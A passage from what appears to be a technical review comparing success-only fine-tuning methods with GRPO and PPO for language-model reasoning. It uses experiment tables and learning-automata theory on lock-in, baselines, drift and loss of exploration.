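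Chaudhry graded the problems by difficulty, sampling eight answers to each from the untrained model. Easy problems had at least six correct answers and hard ones at most one. One training set held 100 easy prompts, and another held 100 prompts split almost evenly between easy, medium and hard. A third, the curated set, kept the 73 prompts from the mixed-difficulty set that had at least one right and one wrong answer among the eight. The curated set tested whether GRPO's advantage comes only from learning on better-chosen prompts, since GRPO gets no gradient from prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong.

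For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model in a single round, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and trained on the rest for several passes. For GRPO, he sampled 64 new answers from the current policy at each of 300 steps. This gave 19,200 answers in total, the same number as for RFT on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry also did 27 trial runs to find good settings for RFT, but for GRPO he used the recipe from *Learning from Less* (Bauer and colleagues, 2026) largely unchanged, without a search. He ran each main combination with three random seeds.

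| Training | Greedy test accuracy (%) | Sampled test accuracy (%) | Pass@64 on 100 test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, easy prompts | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Iterated RFT, curated prompts | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
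| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |

Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most probable next token. Sampled accuracy is its average accuracy over eight answers per problem, with tokens drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

GRPO led in greedy accuracy by 8.4 points with easy prompts, 9.2 with mixed prompts and 10.9 with curated ones. Chaudhry had registered only the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results. GRPO had more attempts in the curated comparison, 19,200 against 14,016, but its lead was similar with easy and mixed prompts, where both methods had the same number.

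Training RFT on GRPO's informative prompts, chosen in advance, did not improve it. It scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. That difference is too small to show that the selection hurt RFT, since evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. But the lack of improvement is evidence against the idea that GRPO's advantage came mostly from prompt selection.

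This version of RFT barely improved greedy accuracy, and two of its three variants finished slightly below the untrained model. Sampled accuracy rose from 42.5 percent to between 51.2 and 54.4 percent, but better formatting could explain that. In a control run, Chaudhry trained the model with GRPO, rewarding responses that ended with an explicit final answer, whether right or wrong. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3 percent, higher than under any form of RFT, while greedy accuracy fell below the base model's. The control had only one seed, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

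GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0 percent of the hard test problems, the RFT models solved 23.3 to 29.7 percent, and the GRPO models solved 40.7 to 58.0 percent. RFT had few correct answers to hard problems to copy. Of the 100 mixed prompts, 34 were hard, but these supplied only 595 (7.5 percent) of the 7,961 answers that RFT kept.

That imbalance doesn't bias the first training step, because a rarer success has a proportionally larger gradient. It becomes a problem later because RFT reuses the same 595 answers on every pass. GRPO draws new answers, so it gets more successes on a hard prompt as the policy improves. Prompts that the policy has mastered also drop out of GRPO's updates. On the mixed set, the share of groups in which all eight answers got the same reward rose from under 30 percent at the start of training to over 60 percent at the end.

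With 64 tries per problem, the untrained model already solved 98.0 percent of the first 100 test problems, and no trained model did better. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The comparison is complicated by a limit of 4,352 tokens per answer, because answers that reach it score zero and the GRPO models write longer answers. On the ordinary test problems, GRPO still leads by at least 6 points even if every cut-off RFT answer is counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. Chaudhry also tested the models on larger problems with more steps than any in training. GRPO scored 3.0 to 8.3 points higher, but the limit cut off 20 to 55 percent of its answers, depending on the run, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about unfamiliar problems. In a later check with twice the limit, GRPO led by 11.5 points on the curated comparison, but the limit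 still cut off 11 to 31 percent of its answers.

Neither method consistently used less computing time. On the mixed prompts, the final RFT runs took 7.0 GPU-hours and GRPO took 27.1, but on the easy prompts RFT took 21.3 and GRPO took 15.5. The RFT figures leave out the initial sampling and the search for settings.

### Reports of near parity

Earlier comparisons had been more favourable to success-only training. Narayanan and Persson cite Havrilla and colleagues (2024), *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, as finding that filtered self-imitation did as well as PPO or better on reasoning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and limits each update by clipping. Once the probability of an action has moved a set fraction away from its old value, moving it further in the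 same direction no longer improves the objective. GRPO simplifies PPO by replacing the critic with the group average, but keeps the clipping.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to GRPO, using prompts from a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Its success-only method, RAFT, sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts in every iteration. A variant, RAFT++, added two parts of PPO, clipping and the ratio that corrects for answers sampled from an earlier version of the model, but still trained only on successes. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

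| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, plain RAFT finished 4.0 points behind GRPO and RAFT++ finished 0.2 behind. On the Llama model, the gaps were 2.5 and 0.8 points. Most of plain RAFT's deficit in these runs therefore came from how it handled several updates on one batch, rather than from ignoring failures. Clipping seems essential, since RAFT with the correction ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

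RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid loss of entropy, which leaves the policy with fewer different solutions to try. This pattern fits the calculation above, in which failures matter little until the policy succeeds fairly often. A comparison that stops early may well favour success-only training, even if a longer run would reverse the result.

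Samineni and colleagues are often cited for the claim that GRPO is only filtered imitation. They argue that because GRPO spreads one final reward evenly over every token of an answer, it amounts to imitating correct answers and training the model away from incorrect ones. They claim that a simplified method that does both performs as well as GRPO. Their results for training only on correct answers are more mixed.

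| Model and task | GRPO | Successes only | Successes and failures | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 0.0 |

The GSM8K results are little help in judging which method is better, because even a model trained only to avoid its own wrong answers scored about as well as the others. On Countdown, success-only training beat GRPO by 6 points on the smaller model and lost by 18 on the larger one. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the two were within a point of each other. Samineni and colleagues give a single score for each combination, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to say how much of these differences is due to chance.

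### What could reconcile the results

The disagreement is larger when accuracy is measured on sampled answers. Xiong and colleagues averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem. By sampled accuracy, GRPO's lead over single-round RFT in Chaudhry's experiment is 17 to 25 points, instead of 8 to 11.

Fresher training data is a better candidate explanation for the gap. Both reports of near parity come from methods that sample from the current policy at every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's main RFT runs learned only from answers by the untrained model. To test this explanation, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, each sampling from the latest policy. Greedy accuracy reached 70.1 percent, which was 3.2 points above single-round RFT and closed about 30 percent of the gap to GRPO. The improvement is not much larger than the variation between machines, and the iterated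 version also trained on more answers and for more steps. However, it refreshed its data only three times, against 300 for GRPO, so the test may understate the benefit of fresh data. Success-only training with new samples at every step would settle the question, but nobody has yet run it on this task.

A control in *HexIt* gives some independent support. Narayanan and Persson took the policy from the first round of expert iteration and kept training it on that round's successes, with as many updates as the main run. Its validation score rose only from 0.533 to 0.540, while the main run, which kept collecting new successes, reached 0.574. The experiment used a single seed, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two final policies just includes zero.

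Staleness is probably worse with less data. At 1,024 prompts per iteration, the collection used by Xiong and colleagues would last about 840 iterations before it had to repeat a prompt. Chaudhry's RFT on mixed prompts made four passes over the same answers to 95 prompts; the other five prompts had no correct answer to keep. A network trained this way can memorise those answers without learning much about how to find them. GRPO returned to each prompt about 24 times, but it wrote new answers every time and so had less fixed text to memorise.

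Normalisation could matter in more than one way, though the evidence for it is thinner. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an unlikely explanation, because Xiong and colleagues found that it added little once they had removed prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. The balance between prompts seems a more likely one. Chaudhry's RFT kept every correct answer, so an easy prompt could supply up to 192 examples and a hard one only a few. Chaudhry suggests that a cap per prompt might narrow the gap. But RAFT pools its successes in the same way and still came close to GRPO.

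Samineni and colleagues' version of GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under the method that used both successes and failures, but not under success-only training. Longer answers mean each attempt takes more compute. Chaudhry's GRPO did not divide by answer length, but its answers still grew longer, so the division can't be the only cause.

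Freshness is the largest factor that anyone has partly isolated, and it accounts for under a third of Chaudhry's gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of failures, its far more frequent sampling or its higher learning rate on the curated prompts, but the experiment cannot separate these causes. It shows that one batch of old successes from a hundred prompts is a poor substitute for GRPO, while Xiong and colleagues show that a steady supply of new successes can be a good one.

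### Why penalising failures can be unstable

Penalising stored failures can also do damage, because its objective is unbounded, unlike that of imitating successes. In the toy policy with one adjustable score per answer, an update towards or away from an answer with probability π changes its score by an amount proportional to 1 − π. Updates towards the answer therefore shrink to zero as it becomes certain, while updates away from it grow towards their maximum as its probability approaches zero.

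When attempts are sampled from the current model, the average update to an answer's score is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the model's probability of giving that answer, so the update shrinks to zero as π approaches 0 or 1. Clipping is an added limit on updates from attempts sampled from an earlier version of the model.

Penalising a failed answer also shifts its probability to other answers. In the toy policy, the update raises every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain most, whether or not they are right. Rewarding a correct answer in the same group counteracts this by moving probability towards it, but nothing counteracts it when every answer in the group is wrong.

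Xiong and colleagues found that prompts with only wrong answers did the most harm in REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, and removing them improved the score more than any other single change. On the Llama model, REINFORCE scored 24.2 with all prompts included, below RAFT's 25.9, even though RAFT ignored failures altogether. Removing the all-correct prompts as well as the all-wrong ones raised the score to 28.5, level with GRPO. So the effect of training on failures depended on whether the same prompt also had a correct answer to compare them with.

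Training can be unstable even with fresh data. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown using GRPO with a single update per batch. Performance improved and then collapsed. Clipping could not prevent this because it acts only when the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers, which never happens with one update per batch.

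Training stayed stable when Zhang and colleagues skipped every answer to which the model gave a high average probability per token (above about 0.86). It collapsed again when they skipped only the high-probability answers with above-average reward and continued to penalise the rest. Penalties on confident failures therefore contributed to the collapse, though they may not be enough to cause one alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that penalising a whole answer also penalises its correct steps, including some that the model was right to be confident about. Chaudhry's GRPO training also made one update per batch and did not collapse, but it stopped after 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues observed that this kind of collapse comes late in training.

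### When training makes a good policy worse

Among these experiments, policy gradients failed most severely in *HexIt*. Narayanan and Persson started several methods from the same imitation-trained policy, which succeeded in 31 percent of its attempts on 64 training solids. After three rounds of PPO or GRPO, the success rate was below 1 percent. With a guard that ended each round's updates when the policy changed too much, it still fell to 17 and 18 percent. VinePPO, which estimates the value of intermediate positions by playing on from them several times, fell to 10 percent even with the guard.

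They also tried POPO, which trains only on successful episodes. On the training solids, one version stayed at 31 percent and another rose to 39 percent. On separate validation solids, neither improved on the starting policy, and the version that had gained in training solved slightly fewer within 20 tries. Success-only training was therefore much safer here, but it helped little.

The test is small, and its conditions were unfavourable to policy gradients. Narayanan and Persson didn't tune the settings for this test. Each round allowed up to 1,000 updates on one batch of 1,024 episodes, so the unguarded methods spent most of their time learning from attempts by an outdated policy. The guarded runs made only 20 updates per round and still got worse, so outdated data can't fully explain the decline. The guard could first act at the twentieth update, and by then the policy had already drifted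 about two to four times as far as the intended limit, which suggests that the steps were too large.

The methods also had different rewards. PPO, GRPO and VinePPO received partial credit for moving closer to a finished division into blocks, while POPO used only the list of successes. A good solution often has to make the shape more irregular before finishing, so partial credit can penalise necessary moves. Narayanan and Persson consider this and the rarity of success likely causes of the failure.

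That comparison did not include full expert iteration. In the main experiment, which used 12,000 training solids and up to five rounds, expert iteration raised the share of large test solids that the policy solved within 20 tries from 20.3 to 35.5 percent. Repeated imitation of new successes can therefore improve a policy on a long task where success is rare, though a well-tuned policy gradient method might also have worked with the same resources.

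Robotics researchers at Everyday Robots and Google had met a related problem several years earlier, while working on grasping and navigation (Yan and Lu, 2021, *AW-Opt*). They began with AWAC, a method that trains on every attempt and weights its actions by their estimated quality. After training on demonstrations, the policy still failed often, and its performance collapsed on all the grasping tasks once it began to practise. They suggested that the many failed episodes had drowned out the successful demonstrations. The collapse stopped when they updated the actor, the network that chooses actions, only on successful attempts.

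AWAC still weakly imitates poor attempts, and enough of them can outweigh a few successes, which is a different mechanism from a runaway penalty. Filtering out the poor attempts removes their influence completely.

Yan and Lu describe a success filter for the actor's updates but not for the critic's, so AW-Opt as a whole is not success-only training. They also found that QT-Opt, which chooses actions by searching for those its critic rates highest, failed to learn from successful attempts alone. A critic presumably needs examples of failure to learn which actions to rate poorly, whereas an imitator can learn without them.

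## Why can an early success lock in a worse choice?

When a policy produces its own training data, an action's share of the successes depends on both how well it works and how often the policy tries it. An early success makes an action more probable, so the policy tries it more often and has more successes with it. A better action that happened to fail at first gets fewer attempts. Learning from failures could interrupt this loop by making an action less probable again when it does worse than expected, but success-only training has no such step.

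### Linear reward-inaction

The oldest exact model of the loop is a rule called linear reward-inaction. The learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions, and each action i has a probability p_i. When action i succeeds, its probability rises by a fraction a of its distance to 1, and every other action's probability shrinks in proportion:

p_i ← p_i + a(1 − p_i), and p_j ← (1 − a)p_j for every other action j.

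After a success, the new policy is a mixture of the old policy, with weight 1 − a, and a policy that always repeats the action that just succeeded, with weight a. With a = 0.1, one success raises that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.55. A failure changes nothing, so the rule is success-only training with a partial step after every success.

Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, trace the rule to mathematical psychology and say that Shapiro and Narendra later introduced it independently into engineering. Tsypkin and Poznyak called this kind of learner a "benevolent automaton" because it ignores penalties.

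The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports the classical result that, with probability 1, the learner ends up always choosing the same action. For any fixed value of the parameter *a*, there is some risk that this is the wrong action, but choosing a small enough *a* makes that risk arbitrarily small. Narendra and Thathachar call the end states absorbing, because a policy that always takes one action never sees a success from any other and so cannot change. They call the rule ε-optimal, which means that a suitable choice of *a* brings the long-run failure rate as close as desired to the lowest possible one.

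### Two arms, 0.8 and 0.6

Suppose a learner chooses between two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Both start with a probability of 0.5, and a = 0.5. Since failures change nothing, only the order of the successes matters. If q is the current probability of choosing the worse arm, the next success comes from that arm with probability

0.6q / (0.6q + 0.8(1 − q)).

This is 0.43 at the start. If the first success does come from the worse arm, q rises to 0.75 and the chance that the second one does too is 0.69. After that, q goes to 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, and the chances are 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and upwards. The probability that every success comes from the worse arm is the product of the whole infinite sequence:

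0.43 × 0.69 × 0.84 × 0.92 × 0.96 × … ≈ 0.21.

In about 21 percent of runs, the better arm never succeeds. For a general a, the probability of choosing the worse arm after k successes is 1 − 0.5(1 − a)^k, and the same product applies. At a = 0.1, the share of such runs falls to 0.06 percent.

These figures are only a lower bound on the risk of lock-in, because the better arm can succeed a few times and still lose. To find the full risk, we have to solve an equation in which the chance of locking in the worse arm from any policy equals the average of that chance after the next success. Narendra and Thathachar describe this equation as extremely difficult to solve, but Norman found a way to bound the solution with exponential functions. Such bounds put the full risk here between 35 and 37 percent at a = 0.5, and between 4.6 and 6.0 percent at a = 0.1.

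| a | Every success comes from the worse arm | The learner ends on the worse arm | Consecutive successes needed to take the better arm from 50% to above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | about 36% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | about 5% | 38 |
| 0.05 | 0.00003% | about 0.3% | 77 |

The lower bound is far below the true risk when a is small. At a = 0.1, the bound is less than one in a thousand, while the true risk is about one in twenty.

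As the last column shows, halving a roughly doubles the number of successes needed. Real runs take longer because the other arm's successes undo part of the progress. The right a also depends on how different the arms are, which the learner doesn't know in advance. With Russo's nearly equal arms, at 0.505 and 0.495, keeping the risk near 5 percent requires an a of about 0.007. At the average rate of progress, the probability of choosing the better arm then takes about 68,000 attempts to reach 99 percent, compared with about 230 for the first pair at a = 0.1. However, locking in the worse of Russo's arms would lower the success rate by only one percentage point.

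Running several learners also reduces the risk of ending up with only the worse arm. Five independent runs at a = 0.5 all end on that arm only 0.6 percent of the time. Finding a good policy among the five then requires testing them, which takes further attempts.

For a language model, the arms correspond to choices that leave the outcome uncertain, such as which method to use for a problem. A clumsy method that reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time can lock in after an early success. A complete answer that is wrong cannot lock in this way if the verifier is reliable, because it never succeeds.

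### Why a correct average doesn't prevent it

On average, reward-inaction always moves in the right direction. Let p be the probability of the better arm. In one attempt, that arm succeeds with probability 0.8p and gains a(1 − p). The other succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − p), and the better arm then loses ap. The expected change is

0.8p × a(1 − p) − 0.6(1 − p) × ap = 0.2a × p(1 − p),

which is positive unless p is already 0 or 1.

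The expected value of p can keep rising and still level off below 1, as Narendra and Thathachar point out. Early researchers missed this. They concluded from calculations like this one that the rule always finds the best action, because the expected value of p keeps rising and cannot exceed 1. At a = 0.5, it rises from 0.5 towards about 0.64, because p approaches 1 in about 64 percent of runs and 0 in the rest. The success rate averaged over all runs climbs from 70 percent and levels off at about 73 percent, although always choosing the better arm would give 80 percent.

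Discarding failures doesn't change the expected update from a given policy, but the learner takes a sampled step, and the next expected update depends on the policy that step produces. After some bad luck, there are fewer chances to correct the policy. When the probability p of choosing the better arm is 0.01, the average push towards that arm is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at p = 0.5.

The learner can abandon the better arm forever only if that arm's probability shrinks fast enough. The chance of never trying it again is found by taking 1 minus its probability at each future step and multiplying the results. This product is above zero only if the arm's probabilities have a finite sum. With a = 0.5 and an unbroken run of successes for the worse arm, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the learner may never try the better arm again. If they shrank like 1/2, 1/3,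 1/4 and so on, the sum would grow without limit, the product would be zero, and the learner would be certain to try the better arm again.

### Committal updates

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) builds a general measure on this idea, called the committal rate. If a learner draws the same action at every step, and the combined probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the method's committal rate for that action is α. A method can be guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition is not sufficient, since a policy that never changes has a rate of zero but learns nothing.

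Mei and colleagues compare methods for training a toy policy like the earlier one, with one adjustable score per action. REINFORCE has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its steps shrink as an action approaches certainty, which leaves the alternatives just enough probability to be tried again. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, has an infinite committal rate. It keeps adding at least a fixed amount to the score of the repeated action, so the probabilities of the alternatives shrink exponentially. They also shrink exponentially under reward-inaction.

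With exact gradients the ranking reverses, because the natural gradient converges exponentially fast and the ordinary gradient only at a rate of 1/t. Mei and colleagues prove that sampling forces a trade-off. Without outside information that separates the best action from the others, the kinds of method they study can either be certain of reaching the best action, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster and risk settling on the wrong one. Their proofs assume that each action's reward is positive and never varies, so they do not directly cover actions that sometimes fail.

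Eventual convergence may also take too long to be useful. In the two-arm example, suppose the policy has one adjustable score and a step size of 1, and chance has reduced the probability of choosing the better arm to 1 percent. Under the average REINFORCE update, returning to 50 percent takes about 540 attempts. From 0.1 percent, it takes about 5,100. A run that stops before reaching 50 percent ends with a policy that still favours the worse arm.

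Success-only training can commit to one method slowly or quickly, depending on how closely it fits each batch. Taking one small gradient step per fresh batch is REINFORCE, which commits slowly. Fitting each batch completely commits much faster, because if all the successes in a single batch happen to use the worse method, training on them can remove the better one.

### When a baseline helps

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient, but it changes the individual updates and so can change which policy a run ends with. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so choosing an action makes that action more probable whether or not it was a good choice. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) introduced the term "committal behaviour" for this. When the baseline is high, choosing an action often makes it less probable, and the policy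 keeps trying others. Success-only training corresponds to a baseline of zero with rewards of 0 and 1. It never lowers the probability of the action just taken, so it tends towards committal behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. They used the natural gradient with a baseline of −1, so the arms in effect paid 2 and 1, and pulling either one reinforced it. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs converged on the arm that pays 0. With a baseline of zero, that arm would never have been reinforced, so the experiment is closer to a choice between two actions that both succeed sometimes.

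Baselines are usually used to reduce variance, so Chung and colleagues designed a test to rule out lower variance as the explanation. They calculated the baseline that minimises the variance, then ran separate tests with it raised by 0.5 and lowered by 0.5, which increase the variance equally. The three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the best one less than 1 percent of the time. All 15 runs with the raised baseline reached the best arm, though sometimes slowly. Some runs settled on the second-best arm with the lowered baseline, and some did so with the minimum-variance baseline.

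That baseline fails because it can fall below 0.7, the second-best arm's reward, and each pull of that arm then makes it more probable. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, pulling the best arm raises its probability, while pulling any other arm lowers that arm's probability, which also favours the best arm. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient with such a baseline reaches the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. Setting the baseline requires knowing roughly what rewards the best and second-best arms give. Mei and colleagues show that if the baseline is above the best reward, every arm becomes less probable when chosen, and the policy never settles.

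Random outcomes make this harder. A success at the 0.6 arm still earns a reward of 1, above any baseline below 1. With a baseline of 0.7, each success has weight +0.3 and each failure −0.7. The worse arm's average weight is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1, and the better arm's is +0.1. Repeatedly choosing the worse arm therefore tends to reduce its probability, but a lucky streak can still raise it. The baseline also has to stay near 0.7. If it follows the policy's own average reward, it falls towards 0.6 as the worse arm takes over. The worse arm's average weight then approaches zero, which weakens the correction.

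*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using the policy's average reward as a baseline can prevent this lock-in. With this baseline, the natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t, even with random rewards. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so no action's probability falls faster than about 1/t and the learner keeps trying every action. Reduced variance can't explain the result, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

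With random rewards, the proof also requires a step size proportional to the chosen action's probability and to the gap between that action's true average reward and the policy's. Setting this step size requires knowing those averages, and a learner that knew them would have little left to learn. The theorem therefore explains why a baseline can work but does not provide a practical training method. GRPO's group mean is a sample estimate of this baseline, but the theorem does not cover neural networks or the way GRPO scales its updates.

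Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a multi-step task. The learner started in one corner room of a four-room grid, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two neighbouring rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. Policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and often got stuck. The lowest baseline produced policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more reward but did not converge fully on the best route. These runs used exact action values, which a real learner would have to estimate.

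### Drift between equally good choices

A policy can also lose actions that are just as good as the one it keeps. Suppose two methods of adding 47 and 38 always give the right answer. Exact success conditioning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. But a finite sample seldom contains the two methods in exactly their true proportions, and a policy fitted to the sample reproduces the error. The next sample comes from this altered policy, and nothing restores the original ratio, so the errors accumulate until one method is left.

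If training fits n successes exactly in each round, the chance that two random successes use different methods is multiplied by 1 − 1/n per round on average. This chance halves in about 69 rounds with 100 successes per round, and in about 7 rounds with 10. Rare methods can disappear much sooner. A method that supplies 5 percent of the successes has a 36 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 20, and fitting that sample exactly then removes the method permanently.

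Reward-inaction drifts in the same way, and when two arms are equally good, a smaller step size a only delays the result. Each success multiplies by 1 − a² the expected chance that two independent choices differ. That chance halves in about 69 successes at a = 0.1 and about 6,900 at a = 0.01. For either value, the learner eventually settles on one arm, and its probability of settling on a given arm equals that arm's starting probability. When one arm is better, a smaller a makes settling on the worse arm less likely.

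Drift does not lower the success rate at first. It does harm later if conditions change, or if the discarded method would have solved other problems that the surviving one does not. Drift may be one source of the loss of variety that researchers measure in language models.

Under success-only training, a model continues to drift on tasks it has already mastered. GRPO makes no update from a task when every attempt succeeds, so the model then drifts on that task only through side effects of training on other tasks. When the success rate is below 100 percent, sampling noise still moves the ratio under both methods.

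### Penalties and artificial barriers

Researchers on learning automata knew early on that penalties prevent absorption. *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) describes the linear reward-penalty scheme, in which a failure multiplies every action's probability by 1 − b and then shares the freed probability, b, equally among the actions that were not chosen. The chosen action loses most when it was almost certain to be chosen, so the policy cannot settle permanently on an action that sometimes fails.

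With b = a, the learner chooses the better arm two-thirds of the time over a long run (0.4/(0.2 + 0.4)), because it chooses each arm in proportion to the other's failure rate. Its success rate is 73 percent, no better than the average for reward-inaction at a = 0.5. Changing the step size doesn't help, because the better arm also fails sometimes and loses probability when it does. Narendra and Thathachar call such a scheme expedient, meaning only that it does better than choosing at random. They note that replacing the penalty with inaction turns an expedient scheme into an ε-optimal one. Ignoring failures thus makes near-perfect long-run performance possible, but the learner occasionally settles permanently on the worse arm.

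In *Absorbing and Ergodic Discretized Two Action Learning Automata*, Oommen (1985) studied learners whose action probabilities can take only a finite number of values. He proved that learning only from successes is absorbing, meaning the learner eventually locks into one action, but also ε-optimal, meaning the probability that it settles on the better action can be made as close to 1 as desired. A learner that updates only after failures never locks in, but it is only expedient, meaning it does better on average than choosing at random.

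A small penalty is a useful compromise. If the penalty rate b is a tenth of the reward rate a and both are small, the average update is zero when the better arm has a probability of about 91 percent. If b is a hundredth of a, that probability rises to about 99 percent. But a weaker penalty makes the learner take longer to leave a bad choice. The scheme transfers poorly to language models, because sharing the probability removed from a failed token equally among thousands of others would give nearly all of it to tokens that make no sense.

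Artificial barriers prevent absorption without using failures. Narendra and Thathachar suggested keeping the action probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so that a learner could still adapt if the success rates changed. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* applies this to reward-inaction by replacing the targets 1 and 0 in the update with limits such as 0.99 and 0.01. The method was designed for games whose best strategy is a random mixture of actions, which an absorbing learner cannot maintain.

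On the two arms, a limit of 0.99 caps the success rate at 79.8 percent. A learner that has settled on the worse arm waits an average of 125 attempts for a success from the better one, since it tries that arm 1 percent of the time and succeeds in 80 percent of those tries. Lowering the limit to 0.9 cuts the wait to 12.5 attempts but lowers the cap to 78 percent. The loss in success rate is far greater when a task requires many decisions in a row. If each of 500 tokens had a 1 percent chance of being a forced random choice, more than 99 percent of answers would contain at least one.

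Chung and colleagues avoid part of this drawback by applying the minimum probability only to the policy that collects the data. The learned policy can then become deterministic, and they prove that it converges on the best arm for any bounded baseline, provided the minimum doesn't shrink too quickly. The data-collecting policy still tries poor actions, and correcting for the difference between the two policies can make training unstable.

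*On epsilon-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm* (2011) explains that reward-inaction uses only the latest result, whereas a pursuit learner tracks the observed success rate of each action. To calculate those rates, the learner has to count failures as well as successes. An action that has succeeded 60 times in 100 attempts then ranks below one that has succeeded 8 times in 10, even though it has more successes.

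## What happens to exploration when failures are discarded?

When a learner chooses between two arms, any loss of variety shows in its two probabilities. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers track its variety with entropy and pass@k. By both measures, training only on successes usually narrows a model more than training on successes and failures together. Methods that use failures also narrow models, so discarding failures can't be the only cause.

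### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a model solves problem A in 50 percent of its attempts and problem B in 10 percent. Training raises the rate on A to 90 percent and lowers the rate on B to 1 percent.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30.0% | 78.3% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

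The gain on A adds almost nothing to pass@8, because with a 50 percent chance per attempt, at least one of eight attempts already succeeds 99.6 percent of the time. The loss on B lowers pass@8 a lot. On a single problem, pass@k rises whenever pass@1 does, so the two measures can move in opposite directions only when they are averaged over several problems.

The model can get worse at problem B even if training never penalises solutions to B. With eight attempts per batch, 43 percent of batches contain no success on B. In those batches, success-only training gets no update from B, while updates from A still change the parameters that both problems share.

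Pass@k does not detect some losses of variety. If the model used two correct methods for A and stopped using one, pass@k on A would stay the same while entropy fell. Entropy can also fall harmlessly, when a model stops producing many different wrong answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* found no correlation between entropy and pass@100 across the weighting schemes it compared.

### Successes alone and failures alone

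The most direct test comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer minus the probability of a wrong one. They trained one model on only its correct answers, to raise the probability of correct answers, and another on only its wrong answers, to lower the probability of wrong ones. They compared these with GRPO and PPO, which use both correct and wrong answers.

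Zhu and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each batch contained eight fresh answers to each of 1,024 prompts. For the tests, they drew 256 answers to every problem and estimated pass@k as the chance that a random subset of k answers would include a correct one. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of problems from American school competitions.

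| Test and k | Untrained | Successes only | Failures only | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| MATH, 16 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| MATH, 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| AIME 2025, 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
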